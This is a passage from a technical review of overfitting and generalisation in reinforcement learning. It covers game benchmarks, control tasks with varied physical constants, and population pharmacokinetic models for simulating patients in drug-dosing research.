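| None (random actions) | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.45 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Level 4 only | −0.51 | 0.99 | 5.93 | 0.07 |
| Levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
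| New hard level every episode | 2.40 | 1.37 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| New level every episode, rising difficulty | 2.67 | 3.35 | 0.96 | 4.28 |

Justesen and colleagues trained two agents on one level each, then tested each agent on the four other designed levels and two sets of generated levels. In 7 of these 12 comparisons, the agent scored below a player that pressed buttons at random. The agent trained only on level 0, for example, scored 87% of the maximum on that level but did worse than the random player on levels 1 and 4.

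An agent trained on four levels scored high on all of them, and scored 1.91 on level 4, which was not used in training. That score is clearly better than random play but less than a quarter of the maximum. Justesen and colleagues call the improvement on new levels marginal.

Because the agent saw a new level in every episode, it could gain little from memorising any one of them. It scored lower on level 0 than the agent trained on that level, but much higher on unseen generated levels. Raising the difficulty as the agent improved helped further, but its score of 4.28 is still well below 6.87.

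The generator also limits what an agent can learn. On level 4, the agent trained on hard generated levels scored below random play, while the agent trained on four designed levels did better than both agents trained on generated levels. The problem was worse in Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, where an agent trained with rising difficulty won 57% of the hard generated levels and none of the five designed ones. One of the designed levels has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. Training on many environments is therefore not enough if they all lack something the test environments have.

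### How many levels are enough

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the gap shrinks as the number of training levels grows. They built a game, CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left and must reach a coin on the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new sets of levels, using both a small neural network and a deeper one.

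The scores below are percentages of levels solved, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Test | Gap | Deeper network: training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
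| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

Cobbe and colleagues plot training and test scores against the number of training levels. The vertical distance between the two lines is the generalisation gap. The gap is wide when there are few levels, because the agent practises each one many times and can memorise it. With more levels, the same number of training steps is spread more thinly. Memorising each level becomes harder and a rule that works on all of them earns more reward, so the test line rises towards the training line.

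Overfitting was substantial with fewer than 4,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues describe it as still noticeable at 16,000 levels, where the small network had a gap of 1.7 points. That is about twice its gap with unlimited levels, where an agent has no fixed set of levels to overfit to.

The table also shows that a small gap can accompany a lower test score, so the two need to be read together. When trained on 16,000 levels, the small network had almost no gap, but its success rate on new levels was about 10 percentage points lower than the deeper network's. The deeper network generalised better from 500 training levels upwards but had no advantage at 100.

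The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a second game, RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9 × 9 squares around it and has to explore to find the exit. Cobbe and colleagues gave the deeper network a memory for this task. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agent solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, its success rate was still about 12 percentage points lower on new mazes than on training mazes. The gap disappeared only with 128,000 training mazes.

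### Randomness that did not expose memorisation

Sticky actions defeat the Brute, and researchers had hoped that they would also detect overfitting in neural networks. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using small mazes containing objects that add or subtract points. Agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes all reached the maximum score of 2.1 in training. On new mazes of the simplest kind in the study, the main type of agent scored −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively.

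The researchers then measured how much an agent could memorise. In each training maze, they gave every object a 50% chance of having its value reversed, and kept the result whenever that maze came up again. An object that earned points in one maze could lose points in the next, so the agent couldn't use a general rule to predict values and had to remember each maze. With 1,000 such mazes, it still scored 2.0 in training, close to the maximum, but about −0.1 on new ones. With 10,000, it scored 1.2 in training, so it was starting to reach the limit of what it could memorise.

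Next, the researchers trained agents with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Scores on new mazes improved a little, but the agents still learned the coin-flip mazes almost perfectly. Adding the same randomness only at test time did not reveal overfitting. Agents trained on 10 mazes did badly on new ones, yet kept their high scores when tested on the training mazes with sticky actions. Making the actions stickier barely helped to distinguish these agents from agents trained on 10,000 mazes.

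The likely reason is that a repeated step usually moves the agent only slightly off course, and the network can recover from there. In effect, the agent has memorised the layout of each training maze, not just one path through it, so it can respond to what it observes, but only in those mazes. A dosing policy that has learned to correct for random meals, but only with one patient's constants, has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on separate environments even when the training environments are noisy.

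In CoinRun with 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues found that random actions during training improved results on new levels more than several standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large network weights. They expect the benefit to vary a lot between games.

### Procgen and altered Atari games since 2025

CoinRun later became one of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that generates its levels algorithmically. Researchers usually train agents on 200 levels of each game and test them on other levels. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used for CoinRun, still show significant differences between training and test scores in all 16 games.

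According to *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), Maze and Heist are the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, and for years new methods did little better on them than a random walk. The paper's agents learn by imitating demonstrators who lack some information about the task, and they do better on unseen levels than agents that imitate fully informed demonstrators. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument that an agent has to learn what to do when it doesn't yet know which environment it is in.

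Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compares trained agents with a player that presses buttons at random on the same levels, a baseline that many studies leave out. He trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount. On unseen levels, the agents clearly beat the random player in five games, but in Heist they scored 2.88 and the random player scored 3.15. When he extended the training to 25 million steps, the Heist agents' score on training levels rose to 6.94, well above random play, but their score on unseen levels did not improve.

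Keshari also found that an agent's score on new levels can depend on how it picks its actions. A PPO policy gives each action a probability. In the game Miner, agents that drew actions at random from these probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels, about five times the random player's 1.17. The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests that a deterministic agent may repeat a failing route indefinitely, though he did not isolate the cause. Böck and colleagues had a similar problem with the looping trajectories in their sepsis simulator. Keshari's results come from a single-author preprint with six training runs per game, so the exact scores may change, but the Miner agents scored below random play in all six runs when they always took the most probable action.

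Other researchers have altered the Atari games themselves. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues extended the collection to more than 224 variations, focusing on changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. They tested agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games with sticky actions. The table compares PPO with IMPALA, another widely used algorithm.

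| Game and change | PPO: original | PPO: altered | IMPALA: original | IMPALA: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Breakout, player and ball coloured red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 3,652 | 631 |

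The known explanation for the Pong result is that agents learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball in the original game. An agent can play almost perfectly this way without learning to follow the ball itself, but the cue disappears once the opponent stops moving.

About 130 people also played 15 of the games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes and played a scored session on the original, then moved to the altered version. Their scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. This contrast probably overstates the typical difference between people and agents, because Blüml and colleagues chose variations where they expected people to do well and most agents had already done badly. But every type of agent also lost a significant part of its score over the full set of tested variations, which covered 17 games.

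No method in these studies closes the gap in general. IMPALA's average score stayed above the level of expert human players on the altered games, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of raw pixels cope well with new colours but mostly fail when the gameplay changes. Training on far more levels, as in CoinRun and RandomMazes, has closed the gap most dependably, but only for levels from the same generator.

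### A new level and a new patient

A Zelda agent trained on one level is much like a dosing agent trained on one simulated patient, but they face different changes at test time. In the notation $P(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$, most new levels put the agent in unfamiliar states $s$ because the layout and the picture change, but the buttons keep their effects. A new patient has a different $\theta$, so the same dose may have a different effect even at the same glucose reading.

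Some of the evidence from games concerns only how the game looks. Neyshabur, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, use *observational overfitting* to mean that an agent links rewards to irrelevant features of what it sees, even though the environment's underlying behaviour never changes. The Breakout agents that failed after a change of colour are a likely example. An agent that receives only a glucose reading and its own recent doses has few irrelevant features to link to rewards, so these results have little relevance to dosing.

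New patients are harder to handle than new levels in one respect. A CoinRun agent can see an obstacle before reaching it, so with a good general rule it can play a new level correctly from the first frame. A treatment policy can learn a patient's clearance only from the response to a dose.

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) describes a game experiment that comes closer to this situation. The agent saw only its own position in a maze, with the walls and the goal hidden, so it could learn the layout only by moving. It had a memory that it could have used to explore systematically, but it memorised routes through the training mazes instead. On new mazes, it never did better than the untrained policy it had started from.

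Patients, however, vary in fewer ways than game levels. Justesen and colleagues estimate that their generators can produce between $10^8$ and $10^{24}$ different levels per game, while a simple simulated patient has only a few constants. Changing those constants also has more gradual effects. In the infusion example, a patient with 10% higher clearance needs only a 10% higher rate, whereas moving one wall in a maze can make a memorised route useless. The 4,000 levels of CoinRun are therefore no guide to how many simulated patients a dosing agent needs, and researchers have to measure that number in patient simulations.

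Sticky actions change the response to an action at random from one step to the next, so the agent has nothing lasting to learn. An altered version of River Raid, a game in which the player flies a jet and shoots at targets, is more like a new patient because the same action has a different effect for the whole game. In this version, the fire button works only when an obstacle is unavoidable. PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 933, while people's scores rose.

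People don't always adapt so quickly. Zhang and colleagues mention a bicycle whose front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebars right. The bicycle looks the same and only its response has changed, yet an experienced cyclist can need months to learn to ride it. Game studies rarely change the response alone, which is much easier to do in control benchmarks that vary physical constants such as mass and length.

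## Evidence from control benchmarks: agents fitted to one set of physical constants

Control benchmarks are simulated machines that an agent has to balance, swing or move by applying forces. Their equations contain constants such as mass, length and friction, which play the same part as clearance or insulin sensitivity in a simulated patient. For example, a pendulum with a weight of mass $m$ at the end of a light rod of length $\ell$ follows

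$$\frac{d^2\varphi}{dt^2} = \frac{g}{\ell}\sin\varphi + \frac{u}{m\ell^2}$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle from upright, $g$ is gravity and $u$ is the torque (turning force) that the agent applies. If the mass doubles, the same torque accelerates the pendulum half as much. If the length doubles, it accelerates the pendulum a quarter as much. Likewise, an injection raises the drug concentration half as much in a patient with twice the volume. The task looks the same as before, and only the response to the action has changed.

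Control benchmarks are only a partial parallel to insulin dosing. A control agent usually observes positions and speeds at every step, and the effect of a push appears almost at once. Insulin acts with a delay, and the sensor measures only glucose, so an excessive dose takes longer to show up in the agent's observations.

### Hoppers with different masses

In the first experiment in *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) used a standard algorithm to train three policies for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. They trained each policy on a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9 in the simulator's units). Each policy became unstable at even slightly different masses, and the hopper fell over when moving forward.

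They compared these policies with one trained by their own method, EPOpt. In each round of training, EPOpt draws 240 hoppers with different constants and simulates one episode on each. It then updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns, for example the worst 10%. A policy trained this way on masses centred on 6 succeeded at almost every mass tested between 3 and 9.

A second experiment varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table gives returns for a grid of test hoppers. A return above 2,500 roughly means the hopper kept going for the whole episode without falling.

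| Training | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hopper with average constants | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
| Varied hoppers, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| Varied hoppers, worst 10% of episodes | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 3,396 |

The policy trained on one hopper failed in more than half of the tests, though its best results were nearly as good as the other two policies'. Training on varied hoppers almost doubled the mean return. Focusing the training on the worst episodes then lowered the mean by about 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, which could be a good trade-off in medicine.

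Varying some constants during training also gave partial protection against changes in another. When Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 but varied friction, damping and inertia, the policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though it was less robust than a policy also trained on different masses.

### Six tasks with varied constants

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) turned this kind of test into a benchmark of six tasks, each with three versions. The *default* version keeps the constants fixed. The *random* version draws new constants for every episode from a range around the defaults. The *extreme* version draws each constant from intervals just below and just above that range. For example, the pendulum's length is 1 in the default version, 0.75 to 1.25 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or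 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

| Task | Criterion for success | Constants: default (random range) |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart for at least 195 steps | Push force: 10 (5–15); pole length: 0.5 (0.25–0.75); pole mass: 0.1 (0.05–0.5) |
| MountainCar | Drive up a hill within 110 steps | Push force: 0.001 (0.0005–0.005); car mass: 0.0025 (0.001–0.005) |
| Acrobot | Swing up a two-link pendulum within 80 steps | Length, mass, moment of inertia: each 1 (0.75–1.25) |
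| Pendulum | Stay within 60° of upright for the last 100 steps | Length, mass: each 1 (0.75–1.25) |
| HalfCheetah | Walk 20 metres on two legs | Power: 0.9 (0.7–1.1); torso density: 1,000 (750–1,250); friction: 0.8 (0.5–1.1) |
| Hopper | Walk 20 metres on one leg | Power: 0.75 (0.6–0.9); torso density: 1,000 (750–1,250); friction: 0.8 (0.5–1.1) |

The researchers tested six algorithms. Two were the standard algorithms PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), and the other four combined one of these with either EPOpt or RL². In RL², a network with memory retains its observations across two consecutive episodes with the same constants. Agents trained for 15,000 episodes on one version of a task and then attempted 1,000 test episodes without further learning. The researchers repeated the whole experiment five times.

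They summarise the results in three scores. Write $S_{DR}$ for the success rate of an agent trained on the default version and tested on the random one, and so on for the other combinations. Then

$$\text{Default} = S_{DD}, \qquad \text{Interpolation} = S_{RR}, \qquad \text{Extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{S_{DR} \cdot S_{DE} \cdot S_{RE}}$$

The Extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates (the cube root of their product), so a single low rate lowers it sharply. Rates of 90%, 90% and 10% give a score of 43%, and a zero in any of the three gives a score of zero.

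The table shows the percentages for the two standard algorithms with an ordinary network, which has no memory.

| Task | A2C: Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation | PPO: Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| Pendulum | 100.0 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 85.1 | 92.0 | 40.5 | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 |
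| Hopper | 15.5 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| Acrobot | 88.5 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 64.9 |
| MountainCar | 79.8 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 100.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| Average | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |

The Extrapolation score combines results from agents trained on the default constants with results from agents trained on the random version. Packer and colleagues describe the separate results only in words, reporting that agents trained on the default version usually did much worse on the random version and worse still on the extreme one.

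The size of the loss depends on the task. In CartPole it is small, which fits Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's observation that the best cart-pole policy hardly depends on the pole. In HalfCheetah, PPO's success rate fell from 96.6% to 38.5%. Agents trained on the random version succeeded 95.0% of the time, so that version is not too hard for PPO. Hopper is less clear, because PPO succeeded in only 39.7% of random episodes even after training on them. But EPOpt with PPO reached 80.8%, so most of these hoppers can walk the distance.

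Packer and colleagues chose the parameter ranges by hand so that a PPO policy trained on the default version would struggle at the corners of the random range and fail completely at the furthest corners of the extreme range. The drops in performance are therefore a biased estimate of how fragile policies are in general.

RL² was designed to adapt to each machine, but it was hard to train. Its average Interpolation score was 46% with A2C and 30% with PPO, and it often failed even on the default version. Ordinary PPO with a memory network succeeded in only 27% of default episodes, so the network may explain RL²'s poor results. Packer and colleagues conclude that a cautious policy that ignores differences between machines can generalise quite well, and that an adaptive policy needs more training data.

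On MountainCar, A2C unexpectedly scored higher on Extrapolation than on Interpolation, and lowest on Default. Packer and colleagues suspected that most of the extreme settings were easy because a large force moves the car up the hill quickly. When they plotted the rewards of an A2C policy trained on the default version, the rewards were indeed higher in the extreme regions with a large force.

The ranges make this plausible. The extreme push forces fall in two intervals, 0.0001 to 0.0005 and 0.005 to 0.01. The upper interval is much wider, so about 93% of draws fall in it and give the car at least five times the default push. The car's mass is never more than four times the default, so in all of those episodes it has more push relative to its mass than in training.

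### Few starting positions

An agent can also memorise a control task whose constants never change. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) studied this by training agents on 1 to 100 random seeds and testing them on 100 others. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the maze experiments.) A seed is a number that determines the simulator's random choices, in this case the starting position and, in some tasks, the location of the goal.

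Training on about 10 seeds was enough to close the gap between training and test scores in Acrobot, and about five were enough in Thrower, in which a robot arm throws a ball into a box. In a harder version of Thrower with five boxes, where the agent must hit a specified one, a gap remained after training on 100 seeds. When the agent trained on a single seed in this version, its test scores rose and then fell, so it lost some of its general skill as it fitted that seed more closely. In CartPole, the agent overfitted when it received images but not when it received positions and speeds.

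The next table gives average returns for Thrower on test seeds, where values closer to zero are better. The last two columns give results for harder tests, which either multiply the starting values by 100 or add random noise to what the agent observes.

| Training seeds | Usual starts | Starting values × 100 | Noisy observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −110.3 | −114.8 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −84.8 | −100.0 |
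| 5 | −52.8 | −64.5 | −106.3 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −70.7 | −103.0 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −58.9 | −93.7 |

Nearly all the improvement on ordinary starts came from the first five seeds. Training from different starting positions helped much less against sensor noise, which roughly doubled the penalty of the agent trained on five seeds.

To test for memorisation directly, Zhang and colleagues made the reward partly random. They divided the possible states into three regions and, with probability $p$, multiplied a region's reward by a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed always produced the same numbers. As with the coin-flip mazes, an agent can exploit these numbers only by memorising them.

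Agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards in both CartPole and Thrower, whereas those trained on 100 seeds had too much to memorise and learned the true reward instead. In CartPole, they did so until $p$ reached 1 and no true reward was left to learn. However, CartPole is an easy test because any positive reward for keeping the pole up encourages good balancing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning generalises well in simulators once the training data are diverse enough. They think this is because simulators contain little noise and few misleading patterns. When they built a task from photographs and handwritten digits, a generalisation gap remained even after training on 10,000 images of digits. Teaching the agent to predict the next state and reward made overfitting worse when there were few training seeds, perhaps because the predictions were fitted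 to those seeds.

The machine's constants are the same for every seed, so these seed counts are not estimates of how many simulated patients an agent needs. An Acrobot agent trained on 10 seeds is like a dosing agent that has treated one patient from 10 starting glucose levels.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find that policies trained on fixed constants do badly when the constants change, sometimes by only a small amount. In *GzDRL* (2026), a framework for training simulated robots, agents had to balance an inverted pendulum on a flying quadrotor. One agent trained with fixed constants, while another trained with mass, inertia and motor response times that changed every ten episodes by up to 10% in either direction. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied constants, the agent trained on fixed constants averaged a reward of 440 and the other averaged 643. In training, the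 agent with fixed constants had scored higher, with 428 against 398.

Tests on real machines give similar results. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes controllers trained in simulation to swing up a pendulum on a cart. Those trained without any variation never got the real pendulum close to upright. But a real machine differs from its simulator in many ways, so the constants may not be the only cause of this failure.

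*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) isolates the effect of one constant, friction, more cleanly. It compares two walking policies trained on robots with varied masses, joint lengths and centres of mass. One was trained with a friction coefficient fixed at 1.0, the other with values from 0.6 to 1.0. On a slippery real surface, the policy trained with varied friction walked more stably, although the two differed little in part of the test. Varying the other constants did not fully make up for fixing friction, which agrees with the hopper result for torso mass.

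*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares training on fixed constants with training on four increasingly wide ranges. A narrow range often improved performance on altered machines, but a wider range made it worse for several combinations of algorithm and task. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that a policy that has to be safe on very different machines may act cautiously on all of them. Packer and colleagues saw something similar in HalfCheetah, where agents trained on extreme constants took shorter, stiffer steps that made them slower but harder to topple.

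Some policies tolerate changed constants without special training. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), all methods did about equally well on a cart task when the masses of the cart and pole changed, which also supports the CartPole finding. An ordinary baseline beat the specialised methods when gravity was far outside the training range.

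*RL-100* (2025) reports on robots that learned partly through practice in the real world. One robot, trained to push an object into position, still succeeded every time after the researchers substantially changed the friction of the surface. A robot that sees an object slide too far can push it back, but an insulin pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

### What a drop in score proves

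A policy may score lower on a new machine because the machine is harder for any policy, because the agent lacks information about it, or because the policy is wrong for it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, use a similar breakdown to bound how far a policy falls short of the best possible one after the constants change. Rearranging their terms gives an exact expression for the drop. If $J^*(\theta)$ is the best return any policy could achieve with constants $\theta$, then

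$$J(\pi,\theta_0) - J(\pi,\theta_1) = \underbrace{J^*(\theta_0) - J^*(\theta_1)}_{\text{change in difficulty}} + \underbrace{J^*(\theta_1) - J(\pi,\theta_1)}_{\text{shortfall on new machine}} - \underbrace{J^*(\theta_0) - J(\pi,\theta_0)}_{\text{shortfall in training}}$$

The shortfall on the new machine includes any loss from not knowing $\theta_1$. In the infusion example, the stored rate scored 0 on the training patient and about −10.5 on new patients. The new patients are no harder to treat, because a doctor who knew each patient's clearance could score 0 every time. A feedback rule that has to estimate the clearance from one noisy reading scores about −1, so roughly 1 point of the drop comes from missing information and the other 9.5 come from using the stored rate.

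Changing the physical constants can make a task easier or harder. In MountainCar, most extreme settings were easier than the default, so the higher scores did not indicate a better policy. Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, warn that total rewards on physically dissimilar machines are not comparable. For some of their pendulum tests, they therefore divided the policy's reward by that of the optimal policy for the same pendulum. When a pendulum's motor was stronger than the original, the old policy scored the same as before because it did not use the extra torque.

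The quadrotor experiment shows that the absence of a drop from training to test can be misleading. The policy trained on fixed constants scored about 200 points less than the other policy on the same kind of test, although its averages of 428 in training and 440 in the test show no generalisation gap. Training scores often include exploratory actions and may understate what a policy can do, which is another reason to compare policies on the same test.

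Testing both policies on the same range of hoppers removes the effect of difficulty. The policy trained on one hopper averaged 1,710, and the policy trained on varied hoppers averaged 3,224. Neither had a memory or received the physical constants as an input, so the better policy had no more information than the worse one. Most of the first policy's failure must therefore come from its being wrong for the new hoppers.

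Pascoa and colleagues show what a policy can get wrong. One of theirs was a table of optimal torques for a single simulated pendulum. When they used it unchanged on pendulums with other masses and lengths, it often did badly. They then rescaled its inputs and multiplied its torques by

$$\frac{m_1 \ell_1 g_1}{m_0 \ell_0 g_0}$$

where 0 marks the original pendulum and 1 the new one. If the motor's maximum torque had changed by the same factor, the rescaled policy was optimal again without any retraining. The original table was right except for its scale. The stored infusion rate of 50 mg/h has the same fault, and multiplying it by the ratio of the two patients' clearances would correct it.

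That correction requires someone to know the new constants. Xu and colleagues point out that different causes can have similar effects, since a heavier load and higher friction both make a robot harder to accelerate. The agent may not need to tell the causes apart if the same action suits both, as with the faulty pump and the patient with higher clearance. But it needs enough observations to judge the size of the effect. Packer and colleagues' benchmark doesn't show how much memory would help, because most of their agents with memory never learned the default tasks reliably. Missing information probably matters more in dosing than in these benchmarks, since a patient's response is slower and the agent observes less of it.

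## How to give simulated patients realistic differences

Packer and colleagues chose the ranges for their machines' constants by hand. For patients, researchers can often start from measurements. Specialists in pharmacometrics, the mathematical modelling of drug data, summarise these measurements in *population models*. A population model combines equations for a typical patient with a statistical description of how other patients differ. Researchers fit it to blood samples from many people, often only a few from each.

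### The log-normal model

A population model usually gives patient $i$ the parameter

$$\theta_i = \theta_{\text{typical}} \cdot e^{\eta_i}, \qquad \eta_i \sim N(0, \Omega)$$

where $\theta_{\text{typical}}$ is the typical patient's value and $\eta_i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0. The covariance matrix $\Omega$ determines how widely the deviations spread and which of them tend to occur together. For a single parameter, $\Omega$ is just the variance $\omega^2$. The infusion example used this formula with a typical clearance of 5 L/h.

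| Draw $\eta$ | Multiple of typical value | Clearance (L/h) | Infusion rate for 10 mg/L (mg/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.74 | 3.70 | 37 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 6.75 | 67 |
| 0.6 | 1.82 | 9.11 | 91 |

The exponential makes the deviations proportional, so draws of 0.3 and −0.3 multiply and divide the typical clearance by the same factor, 1.35.

With a standard deviation $\omega$ of 0.3, 95% of patients have a clearance between 0.56 and 1.80 times the typical value, or 2.8 to 9.0 L/h. A simpler method is to draw each parameter uniformly from within 10% of its typical value. Clearance then ranges from 4.5 to 5.5 L/h, which covers only about a quarter of the patients drawn from the log-normal distribution.

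Varying clearance by only 10% around the typical value can hide memorisation. At the stored rate of 50 mg/h, patients in that range settle between 9.1 and 11.1 mg/L, all inside the window of 8 to 12.5 mg/L. Widening the range to 20% would still put no patients outside the window. In the log-normal cohort, the same rate puts 46% of patients outside it.

### Parameters that vary together

A large person tends to have both a high clearance and a large volume. For these two parameters the covariance matrix is

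$$\Omega = \begin{pmatrix} \omega_{CL}^2 & \rho\,\omega_{CL}\,\omega_V \\ \rho\,\omega_{CL}\,\omega_V & \omega_V^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two deviations. To create a patient, a program draws two independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and sets

$$\eta_{CL} = \omega_{CL}\, z_1, \qquad \eta_V = \omega_V\left(\rho\, z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; z_2\right)$$

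Leaving out the correlation between volume ($V$) and clearance ($CL$) changes the patients' half-lives, even if each parameter has the right spread. The half-life is the time in which the drug concentration falls by half once the infusion stops. It equals $\ln 2 \cdot V/CL$, which is 6.9 hours for a patient with a volume of 50 litres and a clearance of 5 L/h. Suppose the logarithm of each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.3. With a correlation of 0.8, 95% of patients have a half-life between 4.8 and 10.1 hours. If the program draws the parameters independently, the 95% range widens to between 3.0 and 15.9 hours, and 38% of patients fall outside the original range.

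Drawing each parameter independently produces many unlikely patients and some who could not exist. A simulator that varied body weight and plasma volume independently could give a 20-kilogram child an adult's three litres of plasma. Training on impossible patients may make a policy more cautious than necessary, and testing on them can produce failures that would never occur in real patients. Independent draws also produce too few of the extreme patients who do exist, such as very large people with both high clearance and a large volume.

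### Differences that a clinic can measure

Some differences between patients have a measurable cause. Pharmacologists call such measurements *covariates*. A common formula for the effect of body weight $W$ on clearance is

$$CL_i = CL_{\text{typical}} \left(\frac{W_i}{70\text{ kg}}\right)^{0.75} e^{\eta_i}$$

If the typical clearance is 5 L/h at 70 kg, the expected clearance is about 3.0 L/h at 35 kg and 6.5 L/h at 100 kg. The deviation $\eta_i$ now covers only the variation that weight does not explain. For drugs that the kidneys clear, a measure of kidney function enters the formula in a similar way.

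Simulated patients can also differ in their genes. *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* (Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients who take tacrolimus, a drug that keeps the immune system from rejecting a transplanted kidney. The maximum rate at which these patients eliminate the drug is twice as high in those with an active form of CYP3A5, a gene for an enzyme that breaks tacrolimus down. The maximum rate also depends on haematocrit, the percentage of the blood that consists of red cells. At a haematocrit of 25%, the low end of the simulated range, it is more than six times as high as at 45%, the high end.

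Covariates let an agent choose a better first dose, but they can also make a policy seem more responsive than it is. In the infusion example, if covariates explain half the variance in log clearance, the standard deviation of the unexplained part falls from 0.3 to 0.21. A policy that sets the rate from covariates alone, without measuring the drug, would then keep about 71% of patients in the window, compared with 54% at the stored rate.

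### Changes over time and measurement error

A patient's parameters also change during treatment. Population models represent this with a second deviation, $\kappa$, which takes a new value on each occasion $k$:

$$\theta_{ik} = \theta_{\text{typical}} \cdot e^{\eta_i + \kappa_{ik}}$$

A patient with an $\eta$ of 0.3 has a clearance of 8.2 L/h on an occasion when $\kappa$ is 0.2 and 5.5 L/h when it is −0.2. An agent that estimated clearance only at the start of treatment would miss the change.

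Some changes between visits tend to go in one direction. Maurel and colleagues also studied 32 real kidney transplant recipients over 91 pairs of consecutive visits. Haematocrit rose by a median of 2.3 percentage points between visits, and the dose of corticosteroids, another transplant medicine, fell in 82 of the pairs. Based on the published effect of haematocrit on clearance, the median patient's clearance would have fallen to 0.78 times its earlier value. In the infusion example, a fall of that size would raise a patient's concentration from 10 to 12.8 mg/L at an unchanged rate, just outside the window. Random values of $\kappa$ with mean zero do not reproduce such a trend, so a simulator needs a separate term for it.

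Measurement error usually has a constant part and a part that grows with the concentration. In the tacrolimus simulator's standard setting, these are 0.71 ng/mL and 11.3%. If the two parts are independent, the standard deviation of a reading is about 13% of the true concentration at 10 ng/mL but 37% at 2 ng/mL, so low readings are much less useful for estimating a patient's parameters.

### What the agent may observe

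| Source of variation | Example | What the agent can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Weight, kidney function, genotype | The value, if the clinic measures it |
| Lasting deviation $\eta$ | Clearance that is high for the patient's weight | Only the response to doses |
| Temporary deviation $\kappa$ | Lower clearance during an illness | Only the response to doses |
| Measurement error | Inaccurate blood test | Only a reading that combines it with the true value |

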